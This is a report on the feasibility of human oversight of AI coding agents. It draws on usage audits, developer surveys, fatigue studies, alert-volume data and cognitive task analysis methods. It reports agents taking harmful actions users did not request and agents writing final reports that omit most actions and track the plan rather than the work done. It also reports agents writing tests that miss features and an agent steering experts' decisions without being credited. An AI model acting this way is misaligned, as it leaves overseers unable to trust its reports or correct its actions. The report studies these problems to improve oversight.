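Anthropic has published something similar to an audit. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. In 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, where an automated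 check replaces the user's approval, the figure was 2.4%.

These percentages cannot show which mode is safer overall, because they are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 automatic ones, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automatic ones, so automatic mode would have the higher rate. Users may also choose manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems. Some of the harmful actions may have run without a prompt, under a standing rule. Still, the figures show that serious harm gets through in manual mode when users could lose their own data, a risk Anthropic's paid testers did not face.

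### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

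Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight, and it argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

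Other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that everyone started with manual approval because it was the default. All the users compared had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

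Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. When Anthropic used its model to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common was supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gave similar reasons, with 65% saying they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A rising interruption rate shows that users are paying some attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous action.

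A user who interrupts the AI, rather than refusing a command before it runs, also has to notice the problem before the damage is complete. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for a user's attention to drift.

People may also be least involved in the most complicated work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps. If so, part of the decline comes from the workload, and more conscientious users would have the same difficulty.

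### What developers say about their own oversight

Usage records show what people decided but not why, so researchers also survey developers. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents how carefully they reviewed the agents' code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands.

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 65 of 97 (67%) did so, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager therefore cannot assume that someone who reads code carefully also reads permission requests carefully. This matters because an agent's actions can do damage that never appears in the code, such as sending a password to an outside service.

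The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it would include a developer who often approved internet access without close review but checked everything else. For individual types of action, the share of all respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading secret or sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services. Quick approval can also be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake.

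Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may run into more problems, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning overseers about the risks will make them check more.

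Most respondents (83%) said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of respondents reported both. The most demanding activities were reviewing code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct. Agents seem to have taken over much of the work and left people with a smaller but harder part, as Bainbridge predicted for industrial plants. An employer who looked only at total workload might conclude that each developer could supervise more agents.

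Some answers come close to describing infeasible oversight. Of the respondents, 69% said that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. But developers who cannot keep up at the pace their employer wants might be able to at a slower pace. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most could not check later what they had allowed.

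Self-reports probably make oversight look more careful than it is. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 people about how they handled permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Nearly half (48%) said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's paid testers blocked a dangerous command. The testers were different people doing different work, and someone can read a command carefully without recognising the danger, but the gap is a reason to doubt that 48% read requests carefully.

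Neither survey used a random sample. Both recruited people through social media and professional contacts, and Wu and colleagues also used a paid research platform. Fake responses are a serious problem in paid online surveys, so Wu and colleagues reasonably screened out careless and automated answers. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded 251 of the others because people had finished too quickly. But if people who rush through questionnaires also rush through permission prompts, the remaining respondents are more careful with those prompts than developers in general.

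### Fatigue from using and overseeing AI

Overseeing AI may also tire people out. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. It found that excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools can cause mental fatigue, which people described as mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. The paper calls this fatigue "AI brain fry" and links it to more errors, decision overload and plans to quit.

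*AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of the AI users surveyed said they had experienced "brain fry". Respondents were asked whether they had ever had mental fatigue from excessive use of, interaction with "and/or oversight" of AI tools, beyond their cognitive capacity. Someone worn out by rewriting a report with a chatbot would answer yes, so the 14% is not the share of overseers whom oversight has exhausted. The rates by job also suggest that the survey did not isolate fatigue from oversight. ITPro gives 26% for marketing and 18% for software development, although programmers were among the first to supervise agents in large numbers.

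Comparing people who do different amounts of oversight is more informative. *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, by the behavioural scientist Hallsworth, cites the survey's finding that people who did a high degree of AI oversight had 12% more mental fatigue. By contrast, BCG's summary of the study reports that AI can help workers avoid emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks. Oversight may therefore be more tiring than other uses of AI. But people who oversee a lot of AI may have jobs that are more demanding in other ways, and a single survey cannot show how much of the fatigue comes from oversight.

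Even a reliable measure of fatigue would not establish a workload limit, because tired people may still catch the faults that matter. A rested overseer can also miss them out of boredom. Hallsworth warns that one person may face too much checking and too little stimulation on the same day, and that the two problems need almost opposite remedies.

### Alert volumes in security monitoring

Since long before AI agents, security analysts have received more machine-generated alerts than they can check. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a security vendor. In that report, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them, and said that 83% were false alarms.

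At one minute per alert, checking 4,484 alerts would take about 75 hours, which is more than nine people could work in eight-hour shifts without a break. A smaller team cannot check every alert, however motivated its members are, but it could still be doing its job well if it ignored only the harmless ones. The 83% figure suggests that most alerts are harmless, but it must be partly a guess, because a team that acts on only a third of its alerts cannot know how many of the rest are false. The figure also comes from a company that sells tools for finding threats.

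Frequent false alarms also change how people respond to real ones, because ignoring an alarm becomes reasonable most of the time. Conklin and colleagues describe analysts who learn to ignore whole types of alert because they have nearly always had a harmless cause. They cite the same problem in hospitals, where between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid and an intensive care nurse may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day, or one every four minutes.

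### Estimating capacity from the working environment

The number of alerts someone can review also depends on what else is happening. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating an overseer's capacity from the working environment, without body sensors or workload ratings. Their example is a submarine crew member who handles the combat systems and would also watch a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system flags anomalies on that network and explains its reasoning for the crew member to review.

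The submarine already records much of what makes the watch busy. Under the proposed rules, load is high if there are more than 15 other vessels nearby, if the submarine has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour, or if it is at periscope depth. It is low when the submarine is deep and little else is happening. A separate estimate covers how exposed the network is to attack, which rises when outside communications are active. For each alert, the system then combines the risk with the crew member's estimated capacity and chooses one of four responses:

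- Let the AI handle the alert and keep a record.
- Show the crew member only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning.
- Ask the crew member to check all of the reasoning.
- Send the alert to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

As load rises, fewer low-value alerts reach the crew member. This could keep the job manageable, but the AI then handles more alerts without review, and people may come to trust it too much. Conklin and colleagues therefore want the system to keep every alert it handled alone for a later audit, and to send the crew member some alerts for review regardless.

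If the estimates were accurate, they could identify infeasible oversight in advance. For example, a submarine in crowded water with no link to shore might have nobody able to review a serious alert properly, and the navy could plan an automatic response for that situation. But no one has tested the proposal. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that the environment predicts how well people review, a hypothesis, and they say the rules need calibration against real review performance. Researchers could test the claim by planting known faults during shifts with high and low estimated load and comparing the share that reviewers catch.

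## How cognitive task analysis is done

In cognitive task analysis, analysts use interviews and observation to find out what overseers would have to notice and know to decide correctly. Workload measures and usage records show only how busy overseers are and what they decide.

### Why watching people work is not enough

A traditional task analysis lists the actions in a job and their order, which works well for a task like closing a valve. Someone who watched a reviewer approve an AI agent's command would write "opens request, scrolls, clicks approve" whether or not the reviewer had checked the command. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, point out that such lists leave out most of the judgement in a job. In one of their examples, two firefighters searching a burning building stop and hold their breath. They appear to be doing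 nothing, but they are listening for victims, whom they might not hear over their own breathing equipment. Experts also notice when an expected event does not happen, and an observer has no action to write down for that.

Asking experts to describe their work in general terms is not much better. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argue that experienced people often recognise a situation as typical and take the first action that seems workable without comparing alternatives. They may then find it hard to explain what they recognised. An interviewer who asks "How do you review a request?" will probably hear the official procedure. Questions about one real case reveal more of what the person noticed.

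Whether oversight is feasible depends partly on the overseer's expertise. Klein and MacGregor cite studies in which comparing options systematically was ineffective when people had less than a minute to respond. An overseer who has to answer a prompt within 30 seconds must therefore rely mostly on recognition, which takes experience of similar cases. A newcomer with the same screen and time limit may be unable to do the job.

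### The critical decision method

Klein and other researchers developed the critical decision method in the 1980s by interviewing commanders of firefighting crews. The interviewer takes one person through one real incident several times, in more detail each time. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, a guide for engineers (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020), divides the interview into four passes and allows at least an hour and a half for it.

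The interviewer first looks for an incident in which the person made important decisions and someone with less experience might have failed. Routine cases are less useful because people can handle them almost automatically. Klein and MacGregor usually looked for incidents from the previous three months, although they found that people seemed to remember dramatic ones well after a year or more. They also looked for mistakes. The person then tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible.

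On the second pass, the two of them build a timeline of what happened, how long it took and what information was available at each point. They mark the decision points, where the person could have acted differently. A point counts even if the person considered only one option, as long as someone else might have chosen another. For oversight, the timeline should show when a warning appeared and when the overseer noticed it, because the delay reduces the time margin.

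The third pass examines each decision point. The table adapts some of Klein and MacGregor's questions.

| Subject | Question | What the answer reveals about the job |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What did you see, hear or read that told you what was happening? | Which signs an overseer needs |
| Missing information | What else would you have liked to know? | What the interface leaves out |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve at that point? | What the overseer is trying to protect |
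| Options | What else could you have done, and why didn't you? | Which actions are available |
| Experience | What training or experience did you need? | Whether a typical overseer could decide |
| Novice mistakes | What might someone less experienced have done? | Where other overseers are likely to fail |
| Time | How long did you take to decide? | How much time the decision needs |

The interviewer looks closely at moments when the person's understanding changed. New information may only fill in the details of a plan, or it may overturn the plan, as when a commander realises that a fire is too advanced to put out and orders an evacuation. Someone overseeing an AI agent makes a similar change when they give up on helping the agent finish and try to stop it. Other overseers of that agent will probably need the cue that prompted the change.

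On the last pass, the interviewer asks what would have changed the outcome. Dominguez and colleagues suggest asking, for example, what the person would have done if they had lost contact with their team. The answers help separate the cues that affected the decision from those that were merely present. If an engineer says, "I would have approved the deletion if I hadn't seen how many records it covered", the number of records is a cue the screen needs to show.

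After several interviews, the analyst can combine the cues into an inventory. In a study of paramedics, this produced a list of signs for recognising heart attack victims, some of which appear before the standard symptoms. Klein and MacGregor found it especially hard to get cues for decisions that people made by recognition under time pressure. Such decisions are common in oversight.

The method also depends on the person knowing that something went wrong. A reviewer who approved a harmful command and never learned of the harm cannot describe it as an incident. Before a company introduces a new AI system, nobody has any incidents with it to describe.

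### Applied cognitive task analysis

The critical decision method takes practice. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, recalls that interviewers struggled to learn about an unfamiliar job quickly, find a good incident, ask each question at the right moment and make sense of their many pages of notes. The US Navy wanted a simpler method for its training course designers, which Militello and Hutton published in 1998 as *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*. ACTA has three kinds of interview, each replacing a difficult part of the older method, and a table for combining the results. Psychology students could use it after a six-hour workshop.

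The task diagram gives the analyst an overview of the job. The expert divides it into three to six steps and says which require difficult thinking. Someone who reviews an AI agent's changes to a database might name five steps: read the request, check the command, judge its consequences, approve or reject it, and confirm the result. If the expert picks the second and third steps, the analyst concentrates on those in later interviews.

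The knowledge audit collects short examples of expertise, so the interviewer doesn't have to find one incident that covers everything. Each question starts from a known difference between experts and novices. Dominguez and colleagues list several, including these:

- Noticing: what cues or patterns do you pick up that a novice would miss?
- Anomalies: when did you spot something unusual, or realise that something expected had not happened?
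- Past and future: when did you work out how a situation had arisen, or where it was heading?
- Improvising: when did you see that the standard procedure would not work?
- Equipment: when would the equipment have misled you if you had trusted it?

For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a novice would find the situation hard. The equipment question is especially useful for studying oversight of AI agents, because an agent's report on its own work is part of the overseer's equipment, and novices usually believe what their equipment shows.

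In the simulation interview, the analyst presents a difficult scenario and asks the expert to identify the main events and decisions. For each one, the expert explains what they think is happening, which cues suggest this, what they would do and what mistakes a novice might make. Militello and colleagues found that the scenario did not need to be presented realistically, and that a paper exercise with a map or diagram could work. Giving several people the same scenario shows where they disagree and where more than one action would be acceptable. Analysts can also write scenarios about faults that reviewers missed at the time, or about an AI system that the company has not yet introduced.

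The analyst then combines the interviews in a cognitive demands table. Each row covers one difficult part of the job and records why it is difficult, what mistakes people commonly make, and which cues and strategies experts use. One row in the firefighters' table is about where to search after an explosion. This choice is difficult because most training teaches firefighters to start at the source and work outwards, so novices tend to start there. Experts start where they are most likely to find people, and they check the safety data sheets for where dangerous chemicals may be.

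Dominguez and colleagues suggest interviewing at least three or four experts with each of the last two methods. They also describe a version of the knowledge audit for planned AI systems. The interviewer describes the future system, then asks, for example, how predictable it needs to be, what it should reveal about its activity and how it should direct the user's attention. The answers are partly guesses, because people have to imagine working with a system they have never used.

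### What other kinds of task analysis add

Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal into steps and the steps into smaller ones. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, recommends including the AI's steps as well as the person's. For example, an operator might check a reading and adjust a valve. With an AI system, the AI monitors the reading and alerts the operator, who reviews its recommendation and confirms or overrides it. The AI then makes the adjustment, and the operator monitors the result. Writing down these steps reveals work that a manager may not have allowed time for, such as watching what happens after an approval.

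The list has to describe the job as people really do it. Research on intensive care found that nurses sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available, which was against hospital rules. They mostly did this with lower-risk drugs, and they did not want to tell management. An analyst who worked only from the rules would have missed this practice, and an AI system that enforced the rules might have delayed treatment.

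Cognitive work analysis describes what the equipment, the organisation and its goals make possible, regardless of the procedure people usually follow, so it helps with events that no procedure covers. For a database reviewer, the analyst would examine what the backups, permissions and deletion process allow someone to do in an emergency. Dominguez and colleagues estimate that analysing a complex workplace takes several researchers between three months and a year, so few companies would do it for a single approval screen.

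### Judging whether the job is feasible

The interviews show how experts do the job, but the organisation needs to know whether its own overseers could do it. Dominguez and colleagues describe a decision requirements table, which lists what makes each decision difficult and which cues it depends on. An analyst can adapt this into a feasibility table by recording five things for each decision:

- the cue the overseer needs
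- whether the interface shows it
- the knowledge required to interpret it
- the time needed
- the action available if something is wrong

The analyst should write down the cue before looking at the interface, because otherwise it is easy to list whatever the screen already shows and conclude that nothing is missing. The analyst should also check the knowledge entry against what the people who will do the job know. If only the company's most experienced engineer could interpret a cue, the decision is infeasible for everyone else on the rota.

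In an invented example, an online shop has an AI agent that maintains its live customer database. An employee asks the agent to delete the roughly 200 test accounts that nobody has used since 2023. The agent writes a command that deletes every account whose last login was before 2024. But the shop once took over another company's customers, and whoever imported their accounts entered 1 January 2000 as the last login date for all of them. The command would also delete the accounts of these 48,000 real customers.

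A reviewer has ten minutes to approve or reject the command. The screen shows the database's name, the employee's request, the exact command and the agent's description, "Remove unused test accounts". The reviewer does not have permission to search the database. An analyst interviews experienced engineers and times the checks, then fills in this table.

| Decision | Cue needed | Does the screen show it? | Knowledge required | Time needed | Action available |
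|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the live database? | Its name | Yes | Which name belongs to the live one | 15 seconds | Reject |
| Does the command match the request? | The request and the exact command | Yes | The database language and how the shop marks test accounts | 2 minutes | Reject or ask for a new version |
| Which accounts would it delete? | The number of accounts and a sample of them | **No** | Roughly how many test accounts there are | 1 minute | Reject |
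| Could the shop undo it? | When the last backup finished | No, but another page does | What the shop would lose by restoring the backup | 2 minutes | Ask for a new backup first |
| Is it going wrong as it runs? | A running count of deleted accounts | **No** | What count to expect | 10 seconds | **None**, because it finishes in 2 seconds |

The four checks before approval take just over five minutes, which leaves a time margin of almost five minutes. If the reviewer gets four requests a day, utilisation is about 4%. A workload study would find nothing wrong with this job, and the reviewer might well describe it as easy.

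The third row shows that the job is infeasible because the screen would look the same if the command were about to delete only the 200 test accounts. In signal detection terms, the screen provides no sensitivity to this fault, so a more careful or more motivated reviewer would do no better.

Someone who had worked on the import might remember the false dates and realise what the command would do. The shop could teach every reviewer about the dates, but the next fault might depend on some other oddity in the data. Many such faults would be easier to spot if the agent counted the matching accounts before asking for approval and showed the reviewer the number with a random sample. A reviewer who expected 200 accounts and saw 48,200 would have a strong reason to reject the command. A new reviewer might not know how many to expect and still approve it, so the employee's request should include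 an estimate.

Other gaps matter less. The approval screen doesn't show the backup time, but the reviewer can find it elsewhere in the time available. The last row means that the shop cannot rely on the reviewer to stop a deletion once it has started. That would be acceptable if the check before approval were good enough or if the shop could restore everything from a backup. Otherwise, the shop could have the agent hide the accounts for a week before deleting them, so that someone has time to notice a mistake and reverse it.

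A missing entry therefore makes oversight infeasible when the required standard depends on that decision and the overseer has no other way to fill the gap in time. Filling every gap removes one reason to think oversight is infeasible, but doesn't show that it is feasible. Even with the most informative approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The analyst can get an early indication of whether filling a gap helps by showing the request to some reviewers with the number of accounts and to others without it, and comparing their decisions. If reviewers who see the number still approve the command, the table is probably missing something.

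### From the task list to a workload simulation

The feasibility table covers one request at a time. An analyst can find out whether the work fits into a whole shift by putting the same tasks into a workload simulation such as IMPRINT (the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), a program developed for the US Army. The analyst enters how long each task takes and how much that varies, what triggers it, which task follows, and how much it demands of the person's eyes, ears, thinking and hands. The program then simulates the shift, much as Donmez and colleagues simulated missions with unmanned vehicles. Where tasks overlap, it combines their demands and shows when the person would be overloaded.

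Simulations of this kind draw on multiple resource theory, which *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes as the prevailing theory of workload. According to the theory, people have separate pools of mental capacity. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, as do words and spatial information. Perceiving, processing and acting also draw on different pools. Performance suffers when any one pool runs out, even if the others are almost unused. That would explain why an overseer struggles to read an agent's explanation during a phone call, since both tasks need the capacity for language even though one uses the eyes and the other the ears.

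In the database example, a simulation would become useful if the number of requests grew. At 80 a day, the same checks would take seven hours of an eight-hour shift. Under the simple queue model used earlier for approval requests, each request would then wait more than half an hour on average before its review began. The volume would make the job infeasible, even though the reviewer could handle any single request. A simulation could also account for phone calls, busy periods and the reviewer's other duties, which the queue model leaves out.

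The analyst needs to complete the feasibility table first, because a simulated reviewer finishes every task on the list unless the analyst tells the program otherwise. If the list allows one minute to "check which accounts the command would delete", the simulated reviewer will finish in a minute, even though the real reviewer cannot do the check. The simulation would then show a manageable workload for an impossible job.

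Wang and Pinto see simulation as a way to run fewer expensive field tests, which cannot cover every situation an autonomous system may face. But they think people are much harder to model than machines. A simulation is therefore better for comparing two ways of organising a job than for proving that either is safe.

### Choosing between automation and human involvement

Organisations can also use task analysis to decide whether to involve a person at all. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tried this at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They studied three kinds of scientific work: growing protein crystals, identifying genes and their functions, and digitising collections of biological specimens. For the first two, they interviewed 16 experts individually, using a variant of applied cognitive task analysis.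 For the third, they observed the work and interviewed eight curators as a group.

The researchers divided each kind of work into three tasks and scored all nine on 18 criteria, including how complex the task was, whether it required knowledge that is hard to write down, how serious a mistake would be and whether workers enjoyed doing it. They gave some criteria more weight than others and added up the points. A low total favoured full automation, a medium total favoured a person deciding with the AI's help, and a high total favoured a longer exchange in which person and AI respond to each other.

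Photographing specimens and their labels had the lowest total, 16, and was the only task they considered a good candidate for full automation. Five tasks scored between 24 and 30. The remaining three scored 35 each. One of these was choosing new experimental conditions to improve a crystal, where even experts cannot predict what will work.

These results are plausible, but the method is at an early stage. The researchers identified the three groups from the scores instead of setting the boundaries in advance. Two researchers scored each task. They gave opposite answers on about 20% of the scores and resolved these by discussion. The study did not include a test of whether people and AI performed better under the recommended arrangement.

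Adding up points also lets many minor considerations outweigh a decisive one. The researchers rated photography as high-stakes, and stakes were one of the two most heavily weighted criteria, yet photography still came out as the best task to automate. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that some factors may need to override the total, such as an ethical reason to keep a person involved. The feasibility table avoids this problem because a short review time cannot compensate for a missing cue.

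The scoring also differs from the feasibility table in that it helps an organisation decide where it wants a person, but doesn't establish whether that person could catch the AI's mistakes. Complexity counts in favour of human involvement, but Irons and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people find it harder to identify and correct an AI's errors as a task becomes more complex. Oversight may therefore be least feasible for the tasks that seem to need it most. An organisation that finds such a task has to redesign it, have people do the work themselves, or accept that the AI will run without an effective human check.

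## What interviews with overseers have shown and how far to trust them

Full cognitive task analyses of people overseeing AI are rare. Researchers have interviewed overseers about their habits, but without the formal methods, which have mostly been used to study other jobs.

| Participants | What the researchers did | Full cognitive task analysis? | Did participants oversee AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
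| 17 software developers | Interviewed them about working with agents | No | Yes, in their own jobs |
| 12 graders | Ran a grading exercise, group discussions and a design session | No | Yes, for 20 minutes |
| 6 intelligence analysts | Used the critical decision method | Yes | No |
| US Navy air-defence officers | Analysed how they made decisions | Yes | No |

### How developers check their agents' work

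For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen of them had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. The interviewer asked the developers what they did before, during and after an agent's work, but did not go over a single incident with them several times.

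Much of the oversight happened before the agent started. Developers listed things it must never delete, settled on a plan with it, and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. If they noticed trouble, it was often from a rough sign such as an unusually long run. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. An analyst who allows only enough time to type a correction would therefore underestimate how long it takes to intervene.

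The developers found the finished code hard to review because they had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each correction, the developer had to review everything again because the agent might have altered other parts of the program. If each review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs three attempts, the developer spends an hour reviewing.

Developers coped by taking shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan. One read the plan, objected to anything that looked wrong, and ignored what the agent did between the plan and the result. This is safe only if the agent follows its plan and reports any departure from it.

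Kraishan and colleagues (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans and final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. An average session contained about 61 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and the final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving out routine file searches does no harm, but the reports covered just as much in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer could not treat a thin report as a warning. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore be falsely reassured after a large departure.

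Other developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That is hard to guarantee, especially when the agent writes the tests. An agent that leaves refunds out of a billing program may also leave them out of the tests, so the program would pass without handling refunds.

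Developers also skimmed. One compared the agent's changes with its stated reasons and its closing summary, and was satisfied when they matched. But all three can match even when the agent has misunderstood the task.

When developers knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A usage record would show a thorough review, but someone who barely knows a language can read every line and still miss a serious mistake. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed. Comparing their answers helps catch random errors, but both agents may make the same mistake if the prompt is misleading.

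Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether these habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, then settled on calling them imperfect but necessary. The interviews don't quite establish that the habits are necessary. One developer said that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", so he might have managed it at a slower pace. Another said he read and approved every line of code in serious projects.

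All three researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. The developers were also heavy users with generous budgets. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder, which seems likely. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, so the interviews provide little evidence about overseeing an agent that works alone for hours.

### Graders who tried to check everything

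In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people oversaw an AI and then discussed the experience. Each workshop had three participants with experience of grading in computer science or psychology. The AI had marked 41 answers to each of two exercises, and participants had 20 minutes to check its marking. Checking all 82 answers would have left less than 15 seconds for each.

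Most participants nevertheless began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups concluded that this was inefficient and that they could not finish this way. One participant pointed out that they still had to read and assess everything and then also compare the marks, which would take longer than grading without the AI.

Participants said they started this way out of habit, because the answers were laid out like an ordinary set of exams. They also said they knew little about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, which made it hard to decide where to look.

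Participants then suggested checking only some of the answers, such as unusual ones, those given full marks or none, and those where a few points decided whether the student passed. Suppose 8 of the 82 marks were wrong and an overseer had time to check 20 answers properly. A random 20 would contain about two of the errors. Choosing the extreme marks would catch more only if the AI made mistakes more often on those answers, and participants were guessing that it did.

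How people felt about the work also affected which errors they looked for. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for answers the AI had marked too strictly and had a better experience. If an organisation's overseers all preferred to raise marks, its grading might become too generous even though everyone was conscientious.

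In the second session, participants designed their own screens. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it would have encouraged them to grade everything again. Without it, the overseer can concentrate on finding patterns of error, but the organisation has to accept that nobody will check most of the marks.

Participants called their first approach inefficient based on their own experience. The workshops collected opinions and designs but did not measure how many wrong marks people caught with each approach. The researchers also set the 20-minute limit, and participants had almost no experience of using AI for grading. Still, the exercise shows that competent people may spend their time on an infeasible version of a job if nobody has told them what they are expected to catch.

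### Intelligence analysts and naval officers

In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong used the critical decision method to interview six experienced analysts who worked in British defence intelligence. Each analyst described one memorable task from beginning to end. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes, at most half the time the engineers' guide to the method recommends.

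Much of the analysts' skill lay in noticing what was unusual. One described going through a day's reports and finding two things that stood out. An unusual report might reveal a new military capability or activity in an area where there had been none. Nothing in the report would mark it as unusual, so the analyst had to remember what earlier reports contained. Analysts also had to judge when they had done enough research. They relied on colleagues to challenge their conclusions, and one would appoint somebody to argue the opposite case.

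In an earlier version of the paper, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues consider a program that would extract names and other details from reports and put them in a database. The program might save analysts a lot of reading, but they learn what is normal by reading those reports, so after a few years they might no longer recognise a report that ought to worry them. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators, and these interviews add a specific example of a routine task that analysts' judgement depends on. A feasibility table drawn up before the program was introduced might correctly record that the analysts had the necessary knowledge, but be wrong a few years later. This loss of knowledge is a prediction, though, because the researchers did not study analysts who had used such a program.

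The analysts usually had time to think, but naval officers defending a cruiser against air attack may have very little. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) studied such officers, who used a computerised combat system called AEGIS, in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*. They wanted to know which decisions the officers made, how they made them and which cues they needed. Kaempf continued to study naval decisions with Klein and other colleagues in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (1996).

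The main tasks of the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons, were to work out what was happening and then choose a response. For the first task, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching events to past experience, and another 12% involved putting together a story to explain what they were seeing. The US Navy used these findings to design displays that supported both ways of thinking.

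If overseers of AI also rely on matching problems to ones they have seen before, everyone who supervises a new system starts as a newcomer, because nobody has seen many of its failures. They will have to work out an explanation more often, which probably takes longer than matching.

Matching can also produce the wrong answer. Other naval research found that crews sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information. The 87% figure measures how officers reached their conclusions, not how often they were right.

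### Reasons that experts don't give

Experts may leave out cues they cannot describe, and they may also give a sensible reason for a decision that had a different cause. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted being influenced, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

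Researchers at Anthropic found something similar among people working with an AI agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision, the researchers flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know that its preference was random.

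Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about half the time, because a coin flip determined which option was the agent's. This means people chose a given option 72 percentage points more often when it was the agent's than when the alternative was.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. An interviewer would have learned almost nothing about the agent's influence from these explanations.

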